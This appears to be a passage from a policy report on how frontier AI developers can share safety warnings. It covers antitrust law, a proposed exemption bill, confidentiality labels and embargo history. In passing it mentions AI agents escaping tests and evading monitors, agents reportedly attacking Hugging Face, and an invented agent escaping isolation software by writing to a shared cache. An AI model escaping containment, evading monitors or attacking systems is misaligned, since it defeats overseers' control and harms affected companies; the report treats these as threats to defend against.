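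A larger membership makes it harder to identify who sent an ordinary finding, such as a flaw in popular software. It helps less with a finding about frontier reasoning models, because perhaps only six of thirty members train such models.

Decisions also become harder as membership grows. Six legal departments can approve each change to a contract, but among thirty, one reluctant department could hold up everyone. New members should sign the existing text, and a two-thirds vote should be enough to amend the handling rules. But members relied on the limits on use when they disclosed their findings, so any loosening of those limits should apply only to information shared after the change.

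Membership should grow in batches, starting with the remaining frontier developers, then code hosts and cloud companies, then testing firms. After each batch joins, the desk can send a practice alert at an inconvenient hour and time the replies. If confirmations slow from twenty minutes to three hours, the next batch should wait until the desk has fixed the contact list.

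## Finding out what antitrust law allows

Even with a good contract, members of a network can face a claim that they used the network to avoid competing. They need to know in advance which conversations are lawful, because nobody will wait for a legal memo during an attack.

### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US statute of 1890, forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. It applies only if two or more independent parties have made an agreement. A court can infer an unwritten agreement from what the parties did and said to each other. A developer that decides alone to hold back a model doesn't break Section 1, even if its rivals later make the same decision for their own reasons.

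Individuals who make an agreement that violates antitrust law can go to prison for up to ten years, and a company can be fined $100 million or more. Customers and competitors harmed by the agreement can also sue for three times their losses.

Read literally, the ban would cover almost every business contract, so the courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints. They treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal in themselves, or "per se". If competitors agree to fix prices, divide up customers or cut output, and no joint project needs the restriction, they lose as soon as the plaintiff proves the agreement. They can't defend it by arguing that it did some good.

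Courts judge most other agreements by their effects, under the "rule of reason". The plaintiff has to show that the agreement harmed competition. The defendants can then point to a benefit for competition, such as a better product. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the defendants could have achieved the same benefit in a less restrictive way.

Exchanges of information usually fall under the rule of reason. The leading case is *United States v. Container Corporation of America* (1969), which concerned 18 companies that shipped about 90% of the cardboard boxes produced in the south-eastern United States. When one company asked a rival what it had last charged or quoted a particular customer, the rival usually answered, expecting the same in return. The companies had not agreed to charge any particular price, but the Supreme Court still found a violation because a few sellers dominated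 the market, the boxes were nearly identical, and knowing each other's current prices discouraged the companies from undercutting one another. In *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), the Court said that such exchanges are not illegal in themselves. Courts have to consider the structure of the industry and the kind of information exchanged.

Those two factors give a mixed result for AI. Only a few companies train frontier models, and a warning sent to a rival is current, specific and secret, all of which counts against the companies. But an attacker's prompt contains no information about prices, and models differ far more than cardboard boxes do, which makes it harder for developers to converge on a common price.

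A safety motive helps less in antitrust cases than engineers might expect. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because competitors cannot justify a restraint under the Sherman Act by arguing that competition itself is harmful. An agreement between AI developers to slow down because racing is dangerous would face the same objection.

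### The European rule

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements and "concerted practices" that have the object or effect of restricting competition. A concerted practice can be looser than an agreement, and in a 2009 case about Dutch mobile operators, the EU's Court of Justice held that a single meeting can be enough. The court also presumes that a company that receives a rival's plans and stays in the market takes them into account. Companies can defend an agreement by showing that it brings benefits, that consumers get a fair share of them, that the restriction is indispensable and that enough competition remains. Companies must judge for themselves whether they meet these conditions, and fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover.

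The European Commission has applied the rule to technical cooperation that involved no price-fixing. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they and Daimler, which escaped a fine by reporting the cartel, had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. The Commission accepted that carmakers may cooperate on technology but objected to their agreeing to limit how far it went. Developers that sell in Europe would have to follow this rule even if Congress exempted them from American antitrust law.

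### From sharing a jailbreak to delaying a release

The ratings below are judgements, since no court has yet ruled on any of this conduct between AI developers.

| Conduct | What rivals learn or give up | Likely treatment in a US court | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing a jailbreak | How an outsider attacks a model | Rule of reason, with little harm to weigh | Low |
| Sharing a capability result | What a rival's product can do | Rule of reason, depending on timing and detail | Low after release, medium before |
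| Agreeing on a test | The freedom to choose their own test | Rule of reason, depending on whom the test shuts out | Medium |
| Agreeing to delay a release | The freedom to decide when to sell | Possibly illegal in itself | High |

Sharing a jailbreak warning, or evidence that a customer seems to be copying models, is safe under antitrust law as long as each recipient decides alone how to respond. When OpenAI, Anthropic and Google shared information about adversarial distillation in April 2026, each could lawfully use what it learned to close a suspicious account. If they had agreed that none of them would serve that customer, the customer could have called the agreement a group boycott. The network's rules should therefore forbid members from promising one another what they will do about a particular customer.

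Capability results carry more risk because they describe a product. If a developer hears that a rival's next model can find software flaws on its own, it can estimate how far behind it is and may feel more or less pressure to hurry because of a competitor's plans. Leaving out the model's name, score and expected release date removes most of that information but still allows a useful warning, such as "models trained in this way may pass your threshold for cyberattacks, so test for it now". If the details matter, the developer sharing the result can send them to a government institute or an evaluator, since neither sells competing models.

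Competitors often agree on tests, which helps customers compare products. The antitrust risk arises when a company must pass the test to sell its product. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel conduit, the piping that protects electrical wires in buildings, wanted to keep plastic conduit out of the model electrical code. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote against a proposal to approve plastic conduit, which narrowly failed. The Supreme Court denied them the antitrust immunity that companies have when they lobby a government. An AI safety test that only companies with closed models can pass would invite the same complaint, especially if those companies wrote it. Publishing the test, giving outsiders a vote and leaving each developer free to use another test would reduce the risk.

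Companies that agree to delay a release stop competing on what their customers want most, which is a better model sooner. In 1969 the Justice Department brought an antitrust case accusing the large US carmakers of agreeing to hold back pollution controls until a common date. The carmakers settled without a trial, so the case set no legal rule. AI developers would have a more sympathetic motive, since they would be delaying a product to protect the public. They could also ask for the rule of reason if the delay were short and tied to a flaw that they were repairing together. They would still be taking a considerable risk, because in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

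Suppose two developers each have an unreleased model that gives useful help with a pathogen, and one phones the other. Saying "Test for this before you ship" is a lawful warning. If the caller adds, "We're holding ours until March," it has disclosed its release plan, and if the rival then waits until March too, a plaintiff can ask a court to infer an agreement. Saying "Let's both hold until March" proposes an agreement explicitly. A release date may be the only difference between the lawful call and the legally risky one, so staff on the network's contact list should learn to leave release dates out.

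### Guidance the agencies have given and withdrawn

The most useful official document is the *Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing of Cybersecurity Information*, which the Justice Department and the FTC issued in April 2014. The agencies wrote that antitrust law should not be an obstacle to legitimate sharing of cyber-threat information, and that they would review such sharing under the rule of reason. This information is usually technical and very different from prices, output or business plans, so sharing it is unlikely to harm competition.

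The same reasoning applies well to jailbreaks, poisoned data and an intruder's network addresses. It applies less well to capability results, because these are about a company's own product, and it doesn't support an agreement on timing. The statement also describes only how two agencies interpret the law, so it can't prevent a customer from suing.

Broader guidance on joint projects no longer exists. The agencies' collaboration guidelines, published in 2000, explained how they would analyse everything from joint research to joint selling, and included a "safety zone" for collaborations whose members together held no more than 20% of the affected market. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, near the end of the Biden administration, saying they were out of date. The FTC's vote was 3 to 2, with Andrew Ferguson, now its chairman, voting against. In 2026 the agencies opened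 an inquiry into replacing the guidelines. The largest AI developers would probably have exceeded 20% together anyway, but smaller firms that want to pool their safety research lost a simple rule they could apply without a lawyer.

A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter. The company describes its proposed conduct in writing, and the department replies whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The process covers only future conduct, so a network has to apply before it starts. Two past letters dealt with arrangements similar to an AI safety network. In 2000 the department cleared a plan by the Electric Power Research Institute for energy companies to exchange information on cyber and physical security. In 2014 it cleared a plan by the security company CyberPoint for a platform on which companies could share cyber-threat reports anonymously. In both cases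 the applicants had promised to keep competitively sensitive information out.

The department relaunched the letters in July 2026 and withdrew an old one in August. A letter has always stated only the department's present intentions, but a withdrawal makes applicants more aware of this. A letter also does not bind private plaintiffs. It is still worth having, because the department is unlikely to prosecute a company that has described its conduct openly and received a favourable reply. The request normally becomes public, so an application should describe the network's rules and contain no actual findings.

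Congress has also passed two general statutes that rivals could use, which Mondaq's *Antitrust Exemptions For Competitor Collaborations In The Spotlight* compares. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge qualifying joint ventures and standards bodies under the rule of reason, and it limits the damages they can owe. In return, they tell the two agencies who is taking part and why. The Act would suit developers who want to build a shared test, but it would not make an unreasonable agreement lawful.

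Section 708 of the Defense Production Act gives stronger protection to competitors who carry out a voluntary agreement that the president has initiated. The attorney general first has to consult the FTC chairman and find that the agreement serves a national-defence objective that less restrictive means could not reasonably achieve. Meetings are normally public but can be closed when defence or confidentiality requires it. According to Mondaq, President Trump has used the procedure twice in his second term, for munitions and for nuclear energy, and no published court decision has tested its limits.

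Section 708 could in principle already cover a coordinated pause, with the government present, but it would need a willing president. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that on 14 September 2026 Trump dismissed the industry's calls for a slowdown and described the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world as a "hoax". The Section 708 procedure also takes too long to use during an incident, unless officials and companies have agreed on the text beforehand.

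Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, thinks the existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the public debate suggests (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). That seems right for warnings and tests, but only Section 708 offers much room for delays.

### The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act

On 23 July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill to exempt some of this conduct from antitrust law. Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides led a bipartisan group of sponsors in the House. The bill came two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, but its sponsors mostly talked about China. Banks' office presented it as a way to fight espionage and distillation, citing reports that Chinese actors had used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts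 to collect millions of answers from US models (Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026)).

The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* lists six covered risks. They are misuse or theft of AI by a "covered nation" (defined in statute as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea), help with weapons, disruption of critical infrastructure, loss of human control or oversight, dangerous self-improvement, and vulnerability to unauthorised access. Most are qualified by a threshold such as "substantially" or "significant". The list was clearly written with catastrophes in mind, and ordinary safety findings fit it to varying degrees.

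| Finding | Relevant risk in the bill | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak that gives substantial help with a pathogen | Weapons | Yes |
| Jailbreak that produces sexual images of real people | None | Probably not |
| Theft of model weights by Chinese state hackers | Covered nation, unauthorised access | Yes |
| Distillation by an American or French competitor | Unauthorised access | Only if it creates a substantial risk of another listed harm |
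| Agent that escapes a test and evades its monitors | Loss of control | Probably |
| Training bug that scores a model's private reasoning | Loss of oversight | Arguable |
| Measurement of how fast AI is automating AI research | Self-improvement | Only if it creates a substantial risk of another listed harm |

An engineer can't be expected to sort a finding into these categories in the middle of the night. Antitrust risk is low in most doubtful cases anyway, so the network should share those findings under its ordinary rules and treat the exemption as extra protection if it applies.

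The exchange exemption lets two or more non-federal entities exchange information or assistance about a covered risk. "Assistance" includes software, hardware, data and staff, so one developer could lend another its engineers during an incident. "Non-federal entity" is broad enough to include evaluators, cloud companies and victims such as Hugging Face. The exemption doesn't permit price-fixing, dividing markets, monopolising, boycotts or the exchange of price or cost information. Because it doesn't permit boycotts, an agreement to cut off a suspected distiller would still be risky, even though distillation is the sponsors' main example.

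The companies must act in good faith and for the exclusive purpose of dealing with the risk. A purpose still counts as exclusive if no more than an insubstantial part of the action has another purpose. Distillation is again the difficult case, because a developer that stops someone from copying its model protects both national security and its own revenue, and a plaintiff would say that the revenue was a substantial reason. Reports of training mistakes and escaped agents would pass this test more easily, since the sender gains so little from them.

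A recipient must also use the information for a security purpose and already have reasonable internal controls that limit other uses. A company that takes its first emergency call before setting up such controls could lose the protection. The text puts these conditions on the recipient, so a sender appears to keep its protection if the recipient fails to meet them.

**The delay exemption.** Companies may also agree to delay or limit the release, use, development, training, testing or evaluation of AI if their only purpose is to reduce a covered risk. They must first send the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division a written notice explaining the specific risk and the scope of the restriction.

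The exemption for delays goes much further than the one for exchanging information. Companies must give notice, but they don't need approval or have to wait, and the bill sets no limit on how long the delay may last. The list of forbidden conduct, which includes price-fixing and boycotts, applies only to exchanges of information. Banks' office describes the bill as explicitly prohibiting all such conduct, which is broader than the text. A price-fixing deal disguised as a delay would presumably fail the exclusive-purpose test, but a court would have to decide.

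Ten days earlier, the sponsors had filed a narrower version as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Its text appears in an issue of the Congressional Record titled *Senate Resolution 801* (2026), after an unrelated item. The amendment protected companies that exchanged information to coordinate a delay, and the later bill also protects the agreement to delay. The change makes sense because permission to discuss a delay is of limited use if carrying it out remains illegal, but it also puts the most controversial part of the proposal at its centre.

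The notice stays secret. It is exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and officials may use it only to seek an injunction under the bill. If OpenAI and Google told the antitrust division that their new models could help to build a biological weapon, the division could probably consult technical experts about whether to go to court. But the bill doesn't require it to inform the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which would need to know for other reasons. An amendment requiring the division to pass every notice on to the center would fix this.

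**Burden of proof.** The exemption is an affirmative defence, so the companies have to prove, on the balance of probabilities, that they acted in good faith and for the exclusive purpose. A lawsuit can therefore go ahead, including demands for documents, until a judge or jury accepts the defence. Schiff's office says the bill tracks the 2015 cybersecurity Act (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, 2026). The bill is weaker in this respect, because the 2015 Act tells courts to dismiss claims over lawful sharing.

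**Injunctions.** The attorney general can ask a court to stop conduct that violates antitrust law. The companies lose their immunity from such an order if they can't prove their defence, or if the attorney general shows that the conduct is reasonably likely to increase the covered risks overall. An administration that thinks a pause would help China could seek an order against a pause that the companies had adopted in good faith. But it would have to persuade a judge with evidence, and the judge would have little experience to draw on.

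The bill deals only with antitrust, so it would not protect a company that breaches a contract, violates export controls, or is sued by injured people after admitting a fault. It also would not affect European law.

### Whether the exemption is in the final defence bill

In early December 2026, Congress had still not decided whether to include the exemption in the defence bill. The Senate filed the July amendment without voting on it. A day later a motion to begin debating the bill failed by 50 votes to 46, as MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports, so the amendment had no chance of a floor vote. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the legislation, but by mid-September she was describing it as something they had sought.

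That left the negotiators who were combining the House and Senate versions. They had not finished by 2 December, according to Common Dreams. The AI dispute in those talks was over chip exports. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned and returned within eleven days after a scandal involving a suspected Chinese intelligence asset, and members of both parties wanted to add several bills restricting chip sales to China (Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Concern about China could help an exemption presented as a defence against Chinese espionage, but the negotiators might have no time for it, so the exemption is too uncertain to rely on when setting up a network.

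If the exemption is left out, the separate bill expires when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors, Schiff and Whitesides, will have to reintroduce it. They would have one advantage, which is that both will belong to the majority in their chambers. Whitesides is also one of three chairs of a new House caucus on AI safety that intends to help write AI bills, as Lau and colleagues report.

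### For an exemption

One argument for an exemption is that even if a court would eventually approve a warning, the litigation could take years, so a company lawyer's safest advice is to send nothing. Tim Schnabel, president of the Law Reform Institute, supports the bill because he thinks uncertainty about antitrust law is deterring developers from working together on national-security risks such as distillation. The antitrust scholar Daniel Crane also supports an exemption.

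Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI argues, in a statement published by Senator Adam Schiff's office, that once companies can coordinate without legal risk, "they lose the excuse for staying silent". If he is right, an antitrust exemption would be useful even where the legal risk is mostly imaginary, because regulators and the public could stop accepting that risk as a reason for silence.

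The supporters include Gail Slater, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division. She concedes that exchanges between rivals can harm competition but thinks the exemption is drafted well enough to keep that risk small. Google was the only frontier developer among the 14 endorsers that Schiff's office listed. The list also included groups that want strict AI regulation, such as the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety's Action Fund.

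The waiver that Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants would cover the pace of development as well as warnings. The argument for including pace is that a developer that slows down alone loses customers and staff to rivals that don't, so it may carry on even when everyone involved would prefer to slow down. An agreement to slow down together would solve this, but Section 1 forbids it. Clearer guidance from the agencies wouldn't help, because they could only confirm that the agreement is illegal.

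### Against an exemption

Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* also reports Andrew Ferguson's objection to companies that want both regulation and an antitrust exemption. The objection can hold whatever the companies' motives are. Regulation makes it more expensive to enter the market, which would protect the leading developers from newcomers, and an exemption would let those developers stop competing with one another. The administration used the phrase "moat-digging" in October, after AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown (Koenig 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

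Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, who led the FTC and the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, also oppose an exemption. They agree with Ferguson on little else, so the opposition is hard to dismiss as partisan. Smaller firms such as Cohere have the most direct interest. Some of them, along with lawmakers and regulators, have asked whether a waiver would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

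Recent events also give opponents of an exemption some support, because the Frontier Model Forum's members have shared jailbreaks and evidence on distillation without one. OpenAI's Chris Lehane saw no need for an exemption in its talks with Anthropic and Google either. His view deserves somewhat less weight because a company in the middle of such talks can hardly say publicly that they are legally doubtful. It is still plausible, since the talks as reported were about standards and testing. Lawyers spent a year on the Forum's agreement, which slightly supports the case for an exemption, but it is impossible to tell how much of that time they spent on antitrust.

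If the danger is serious enough to justify a pause, the government could order one instead. The Frontier Act, introduced in the House in July, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN. Companies that obey a government order don't need an agreement with one another. But an administration that doesn't believe in the danger won't issue the order, and Amodei wants developers to be able to act in that situation.

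Most of the disagreement comes from putting two very different permissions into one bill. Protection for exchanging warnings would pose little danger to competition, and would mainly save time and reduce worry. Congress could pass it alone, in a version that covers a wider range of safety findings and lets judges dismiss weak claims early. Permission to agree on delays could hurt customers and smaller rivals, so it should come with conditions that the current bill lacks: an expiry date for each delay, a deadline for the government to object, notice to technical officials, and eventual publication. If the government could approve such delays quickly, companies would have less need to decide on them privately.

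### The lawsuit over an alleged slowdown

A lawsuit filed in 2026 alleges that AI developers coordinated a slowdown. The allegation is unproven, and the plaintiffs have a hard task because they must show an agreement. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), a complaint must contain facts that make an agreement plausible, and describing companies behaving alike isn't enough.

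After Amodei published his essay on 12 September calling for a slower pace, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI all publicly agreed with him, WLRN notes. Saying in public that an industry ought to slow down is ordinary political speech, and companies are free to ask the government for rules that would restrain them all. If a company then slows down, it matters whether it had its own reason. A developer whose agents have just broken into another company has an obvious reason, but one that pauses without any incident of its own, shortly after a private call with a rival, would find it harder to show that it made the decision independently.

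The danger for a sharing network comes from the documents that a lawsuit can force companies to hand over. A plaintiff looking for a secret agreement will ask for every message between the developers and will look first in the network's archive. An archive full of technical warnings would help the defence by showing what the rivals were discussing, but one careless line about holding a model back could keep the case going for years.

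Members can prepare for this at little cost. Each message should state the danger it concerns, and the network's desk should remove any mention of prices, customers or release dates before passing it on. An antitrust lawyer who doesn't work for any member should sit in on scheduled calls and end them if members start to discuss release timing. During an emergency, engineers should be able to talk without the lawyer, but they should write down the main points the same day. A member that decides to delay a model should record its reasons at the time, before it hears what the others intend to do.

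## Setting rules for confidential and dangerous information

Sharing a safety warning can harm a company, even when antitrust law allows it. The warning may reveal a trade secret, expose customers' data or give attackers a working method. No single legal tool protects against all of these harms, so a network's rules have to combine several.

| What the developer fears to lose | Example | Main protection | Where it stops |
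|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | How it trains a model to reason | Non-disclosure terms and limits on use | Doesn't bind outsiders who never signed |
| Customers' data | Prompts and account names in a log | Deleting them before sending, limits on use | Some warnings need the account name to be useful |
| Legal privilege | A lawyer's memo on who is liable | Sending the facts and keeping the memo | A court may decide that showing the memo to a rival ended the privilege |
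| A market-moving fact | An unannounced theft of model weights | Non-disclosure terms and a ban on trading | Can't stop someone from trading anyway |
| A method that helps attackers | A working jailbreak | Few recipients, encryption | No contract can undo a leak |

US law protects a trade secret only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A company that describes a training method to a rival without non-disclosure terms may lose that protection. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement, which lists permitted uses, is a model for such terms.

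Sharing information with a government carries another risk, because journalists and competitors can request public records. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 blocks such requests for the information it covers, preserves trade-secret protection and limits federal agencies to using the information for cybersecurity, according to Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025). Other government projects have come to rely on these protections. In July 2026 industry associations wrote that Gold Eagle, the Treasury's new clearinghouse for software flaws, would be "fundamentally at risk" if the Act lapsed, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026).

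California's law on frontier developers, SB 53, protects findings that involve no attacker, while the federal Act probably doesn't. SB 53 exempts reports of critical safety incidents from the state's public-records law, CalMatters notes. Officials may pass a report on, but they must first "strongly consider" trade secrets and security, according to the text on Counsel Stack.

Securities law matters because four of the Forum's six members are listed companies. Anyone who trades on a confidential warning risks prosecution for insider trading. In November 2017, while Intel was keeping serious flaws in its processors secret, its chief executive, Brian Krzanich, sold much of his stock. Intel said the sale was unrelated, but two senators asked regulators to investigate. Regulation FD, a US rule against tipping off selected investors, exempts disclosures to people who have agreed to keep the information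 confidential. A network should therefore get that agreement in writing and bar recipients from trading until the news is public.

US export rules can treat explaining controlled technology to a foreign colleague in the same office as an export. They generally do not cover published information, and the controls on hacking tools exempt vulnerability disclosure and incident response. Most warnings about attacks should therefore be safe to send, but a detailed account of how a company trains its models needs a lawyer's approval first.

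### Labels for AI findings

Cybersecurity teams use the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) to show how widely a message may be shared. FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, maintains it. Version 2.0 has been current since August 2022, according to INCIBE's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*. The protocol has four labels, one of which has a stricter variant. The definitions below follow FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, and the AI examples are invented.

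| Label | Who may see the message | AI finding that fits |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who receive it | On a call, a developer names an employee whom it suspects of stealing weights |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | The text of a jailbreak that works on the recipient's models |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, plus clients who need to know | Signs that an escaped agent is using a cloud company's servers |
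| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's community, but not through public channels | Advice to check whether training code scores a model's private reasoning |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | An instruction to install a published fix |

An engineer who receives a jailbreak marked RED can't show it to the colleagues who would build the filter, so not every serious finding should be marked RED.

Two definitions need adapting for AI. "Clients" are those who receive cybersecurity services from the recipient, which for Amazon or Microsoft could include an enormous number of customers. The "community" for a GREEN message defaults to everyone in cybersecurity and defence unless someone defines it. The network should list its members and define them as the community for GREEN messages.

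The labels also have no legal force. The US government promises to respect them unless they conflict with law or policy, according to the White House's *Federal Government Use of the Traffic Light Protocol* (2024), and FIRST says they don't affect freedom-of-information laws. The members' contract should therefore treat ignoring a label as a breach.

Senders may add their own restrictions, but an AI safety network also needs a permanent rule that nobody may paste a restricted message into an AI assistant or store it where an AI agent can read it. Otherwise, a jailbreak described in the message could end up in a company's chat logs and later in its training data.

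### Writing one finding in three versions

An information hazard is a true piece of information that could help someone cause harm if it spread. Most warnings contain less of it than their authors think, because few recipients need to know how an attack works. Take the invented agent that escaped through a flaw in isolation software used by several developers. The developer could write three messages:

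- **Full version, to the software's maker (TLP:AMBER+STRICT).** "An agent escaped version 4.2 by writing to the shared cache, which should be read-only. It succeeded in 3 of 20 runs. We attach the log, the file it wrote and a script that repeats the escape."
- **Technical summary, to other developers that use the software (TLP:AMBER+STRICT).** "Agents can run commands outside version 4.2. Search your logs since 1 November for cache files that no engineer created. Turn off the shared cache until a fix arrives."
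- **Warning without the method, to everyone (TLP:CLEAR).** "Version 4.2 and earlier may not contain AI agents. Install 4.3 today. If you can't, stop running agents in it."

The summary leaves out the script but still mentions the cache, so a skilled reader would know where to look. Because removing that hint would also remove the advice, the developer should restrict access to the summary too. The developer should hold the public warning until the fix is ready, unless attackers are already exploiting the flaw.

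### The channel

The Linux kernel project, whose volunteers and company engineers maintain the core of the Linux operating system, publishes its rules for handling secret hardware flaws in the kernel documentation's *Embargoed hardware issues*. Each incident has its own encrypted mailing list. Every subscriber sends a signed request, which the response team checks, and the list's software re-encrypts each message for each subscriber. Members may not discuss the flaw elsewhere or work on it using shared company systems. The project isn't a legal body and can't sign non-disclosure agreements, so it relies on a pledge. Anyone who breaks the pledge is excluded from the current case and all future ones.

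An AI network can copy most of this, with the same penalty in addition to its contract. The server that decrypts and re-encrypts the messages is the weak point, since whoever controls it can read everything. The most dangerous details should therefore go directly from sender to recipient.

Email is also a poor choice when the sender's systems may be compromised. After a takeover like the one at OpenAI in July 2026, the agents may be able to read what staff write in the company's chat system. Each member therefore needs phones that don't depend on its network or login system, and a printed list of numbers. A caller can use AI to imitate a colleague's voice, so the recipient should hang up and call back on the listed number.

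The network should log who received which version of each finding and when, and keep the log outside the members' own systems. The log doesn't need the contents of the messages. If a finding leaks, the log narrows the search for the source, especially if the sender worded each copy slightly differently.

Each company should also name one person who can release information, with a deputy for nights and holidays. Having a single releaser prevents two teams from sending contradictory warnings, but that person can become a bottleneck. Google's Kees Cook recalled that in 2017, engineers there who wanted to tell a colleague about the processor flaws had to go through a "somewhat difficult" approval process (Edge, 2018, *The effect of Meltdown and Spectre in our communities*). The releaser should have standing permission to send a warning that omits the method, and the deputy should decide if the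 releaser hasn't answered within an hour.

### The DNS embargo of 2008

An embargo keeps a finding within a small group until a fixed date so the group can prepare defences. In early 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a way to corrupt the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as google.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. A DNS server accepted an answer if it carried the right identification number, out of only 65,536 possible numbers. Kaminsky's technique let an attacker keep guessing without a pause until the server stored a false address and sent visitors to a fake site. The repair made servers also vary the port on which they receive the answer, which cut the chance of a correct guess to about one in a billion.

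The flaw was in the design, so almost every maker's product had it, and a patch from one company would have exposed the others. The makers had to act together:

- **19 March.** CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the repair of software flaws, joins the effort.
- **31 March.** Sixteen researchers meet at Microsoft and agree to release patches on the same day, as eWeek's *DNS Flaw Leaves Major Internet Security Hole* reports.
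- **April to July.** CERT/CC contacts about 150 vendors. It first sends a survey without details to find out who makes DNS software, and then a technical message.
- **8 July.** The patches come out with a public warning that omits the method. Kaminsky asks researchers not to speculate before his conference talk on 6 August.
- **21 July.** The researcher Halvar Flake posts a guess. Matasano, a security firm that Kaminsky had briefed, publishes the missing details.
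- **23 July.** Working attack code is public.
- **30 July.** Investigators confirm the first attacks.

*Kaminsky's DNS Issue Leaked?* (natron, 2008) reports that Matasano withdrew its post after feed readers had already saved copies, and suggests the firm might have published it by accident.

Faber (2008), in *Responsible Disclosure*, measured the effect of the leak. In the group of servers he monitored, 62% were vulnerable on 8 July, and his weekly figures imply that more than 40% still were when the details leaked. He concluded that the long private phase had added little risk, and that the planned month between patch and details would have been enough.

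The secret held for the 14 weeks between the March meeting and the public warning, but for only 13 days after that. Once the patches were out, outsiders knew where to look, and a firm that had been told the secret confirmed a guess that was nearly right. An AI network should forbid members to confirm or correct guesses before the agreed date.

### The Spectre and Meltdown embargo of 2017–18

Spectre and Meltdown are flaws in how processors guess what a program will do next. Attackers can use them to read memory they shouldn't be able to see, such as passwords or another cloud customer's files. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for security flaws, reported them to the chip makers in June 2017. It usually gives companies 90 days before publishing a flaw, but it extended this embargo to 9 January 2018 because the repairs were complex, as SecurityWeek reports. The news came out early, on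 3 January.

The notice that affected parties got varied greatly, according to *Written Testimony of Art Manion* (2018), Digital Journal and Edge's report of a developers' panel.

| Party | Approximate notice before 3 January |
|---|---|
| Intel, AMD and Arm | Six months |
| Linux kernel maintainers | Two months |
| Largest cloud companies | At least 60 days |
| BSD operating systems | Eleven days |
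| Smaller cloud companies | None |
| CERT/CC and its US government counterpart | None |

Joyent, a smaller cloud company, complained that others "had a six-month head start", as quoted in The Register's *Intel alerted Chinese cloud giants 'before US govt' about CPU bugs* (2018). Only IBM said it had contacted the US government before the news broke, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Slam Private Sector for Meltdown and Spectre Secrecy*.

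Manion, who managed vulnerability analysis at CERT/CC, told the Senate that the companies had done reasonably well but had worried too much about leaks. Some of the rushed fixes caused new problems. One Windows update let any user take complete control of a computer, and others stopped some machines from starting. Cook defended the embargo itself and blamed the way companies chose whom to notify. He argued that if the news had broken in July 2017, users would have waited months for any fix.

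Secrecy was already failing before January. Linux developers noticed that Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, was accepting patches that slowed the system down without his usual objections. Andrew Huang, a hardware engineer on the panel, suspected that state hackers had been watching the companies' channels all along. He offered no evidence, but a network should assume that hostile states will try to watch its channels.

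### A small circle or wide protection

Suppose each recipient has the same small chance, p, of leaking a secret in any week. The chance that n recipients keep it for t weeks is (1 − p)^(n × t). If p is 0.1%, ten recipients who hold a secret for 20 weeks have an 18% chance of leaking it, and so do 100 recipients who hold it for two weeks. A network can therefore warn ten times as many people at the same risk if it cuts the embargo to a tenth. Manion also concluded from experience that broader cases need shorter embargoes.

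CERT/CC deliberately tells more people about flaws than the chip makers did. Manion of CERT/CC knew of only a few leaks by organisations the centre had notified, over 30 years and tens of thousands of cases. He was describing his own centre, and many of those flaws probably interested nobody, but the record suggests that companies overestimate the danger of telling more people.

How many people should be told early also depends on who has to act. A developer can block a jailbreak on its own servers without customers installing anything, so early warning can be limited to the affected developers and the embargo can last just days. A flaw in shared software is more like the DNS case. The software's maker needs the full details at once, the organisations that must install the fix need a date and a summary a few days ahead, and the public needs the warning on the day the fix is released.

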